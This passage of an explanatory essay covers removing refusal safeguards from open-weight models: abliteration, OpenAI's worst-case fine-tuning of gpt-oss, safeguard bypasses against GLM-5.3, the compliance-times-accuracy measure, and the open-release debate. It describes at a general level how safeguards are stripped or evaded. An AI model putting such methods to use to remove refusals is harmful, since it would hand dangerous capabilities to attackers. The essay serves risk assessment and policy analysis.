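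A defence that blocked only harmful fine-tuning would leave this more common method available.

### How Hugging Face has responded

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't clearly break that rule, because removing refusals doesn't show what the model is for. In early October 2026, the company took down a modified model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found other models with similar marketing still available, some from the same uploader. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and left the rest.

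Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is a different matter. That seems right, because removal takes little effort for someone who knows how, but a public library also gives the modified models to people who don't. The developer of a popular removal tool replied that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made direct editing possible, said "I honestly feel a bit torn."

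Evidence of actual misuse is anecdotal, since people can run these models on their own computers without an internet connection. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used such a model to research an attack, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls. It also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and simulations of terrorist plots for police.

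### Why losing refusal is not the same as being dangerous

A model can be willing to help with anything and still be of little help, because it doesn't know enough. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measured willingness and knowledge separately and multiplied them:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, measured on a new set of 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy is its score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of related expert knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues used. The researchers counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would have refused was scored on what it knew. The *safety gap* is how much the product of compliance and accuracy changes when someone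 removes the safeguards.

In biology, most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of requests, so the product of compliance and accuracy was below 0.05 at nearly every size. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy, which was about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters and 85% for the one with 405 billion. If both of those models complied with 95% of requests, their products would be about 0.52 and 0.81. The gap between models with and without safeguards also widened with size in the Qwen2.5 family.

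Tests of the released versions would not have revealed this, because all but one of the Llama models looked about equally safe with their safeguards on. Sokhansanj found that compliance in modified models didn't depend on size. The two results are consistent, because a small model can lose its refusals as completely as a large one but has less knowledge. The most common size among the modified models on Hugging Face was about 8 billion parameters, so the most widely circulated models are not the most capable.

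Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a rough measure of danger. A model that guessed every answer would get about 25% on the multiple-choice test, so with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. This credit for guessing inflates small models' scores and makes the effect of size look smaller than it is. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured accuracy and compliance on different questions. If a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, the product overstates the danger.

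### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates measure only the released version of a model, which an attacker can change.

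They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The work had two parts:

1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it further to be good at biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking, on 264 practice challenges.

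The first part is the same kind of harmful fine-tuning as in most of the literature. The second part goes well beyond that, because it is meant to add ability as well as remove refusal.

The biology training raised scores substantially, though mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could browse the web. The main comparison was with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a separate set of tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

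The hacking training achieved very little. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded at all without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen 3). The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but often only by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the competing models, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. When none of the models had extra training or browsing, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

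#### How the results affected the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers two questions about the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and comparisons suggested that it wouldn't. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

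This is much better evidence about risk than a refusal rate, but it can't establish the worst case. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI also defined the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, although outside groups gave feedback.

Six months after the release, Russinovich and colleagues removed most refusals from the smaller gpt-oss model by fine-tuning it on a single training prompt, which was easier than the scale of this exercise might suggest.

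### What other developers have tested

In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what three other developers of open models had published. Meta said it had assessed weapons risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba reported a short test of how often Qwen2.5 complied with unsafe requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its models. As far as the researchers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

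The most prominent case since then is GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Many developers have been less cautious, but the partners may not have tested what an attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning it.

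Z.ai also added safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

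In September, after GLM-5.3 was released, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of its hacking abilities. Twelve days later, researchers at Anthropic published their own, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, without retraining it. When they removed the safeguards altogether, the model complied with every harmful request in another set of tests. Anthropic sells competing closed models, but the government assessment also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Tests done after release can inform defenders, but they cannot affect the decision to release the model.

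### The dispute over open release

One side holds that developers should judge an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards. Removing refusals takes few resources, and every defence built into the weights so far has failed against a determined attacker or protected only a narrow area of knowledge. The developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, but UK AISI notes that releasing the weights permanently removes all of these options.

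Supporters of open models point out that businesses and researchers can run them privately, adapt them and usually pay less. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Open models also help defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach that involved OpenAI's models, leading US models refused to help, so the company used an earlier GLM model.

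Supporters of open release also argue that a new model adds little risk if attackers already have similar tools. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF book cited earlier, made a related point on October 6, as Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. He observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model more than a month after its release, and argued that this weakens the case for banning open models. His observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran in private.

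Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open release, and Anthropic makes its money from closed models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants more open American models, and Nvidia sells AI chips and is buying Hugging Face. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that the alarm over open models is at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for direct editing.) These motives are a good reason to prefer independent tests, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

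The disagreement is only partly about how to test, since OpenAI released its models openly and still tested versions that did not refuse. Choosing what to compare the result with is harder. A developer can ask whether the modified model crosses a fixed danger threshold, or whether it is much more dangerous than the models people can already download.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second comparison. Suppose that a score of 80 on some test indicates serious danger and the best open model scores 60. If each new release scores 3 points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, but the seventh release will score above 80. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

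### What the narrowing gap changes

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that it performed below o3, a closed model the company had judged under the danger threshold. That argument gets harder to make as open models approach closed models that their developers consider too dangerous for general release. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests on known browser vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

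Other tests suggest a larger gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

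A small gap strengthens the case for testing models without their safeguards, because the models those safeguards restrain are now more capable. It also strengthens the next developer's argument that releasing a similar model adds little risk. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, withholding another model of the same ability would deny attackers very little.

The gap also limits how long defenders have to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If open models follow six or seven months behind, defenders have about that long to find and fix such flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its refusals.
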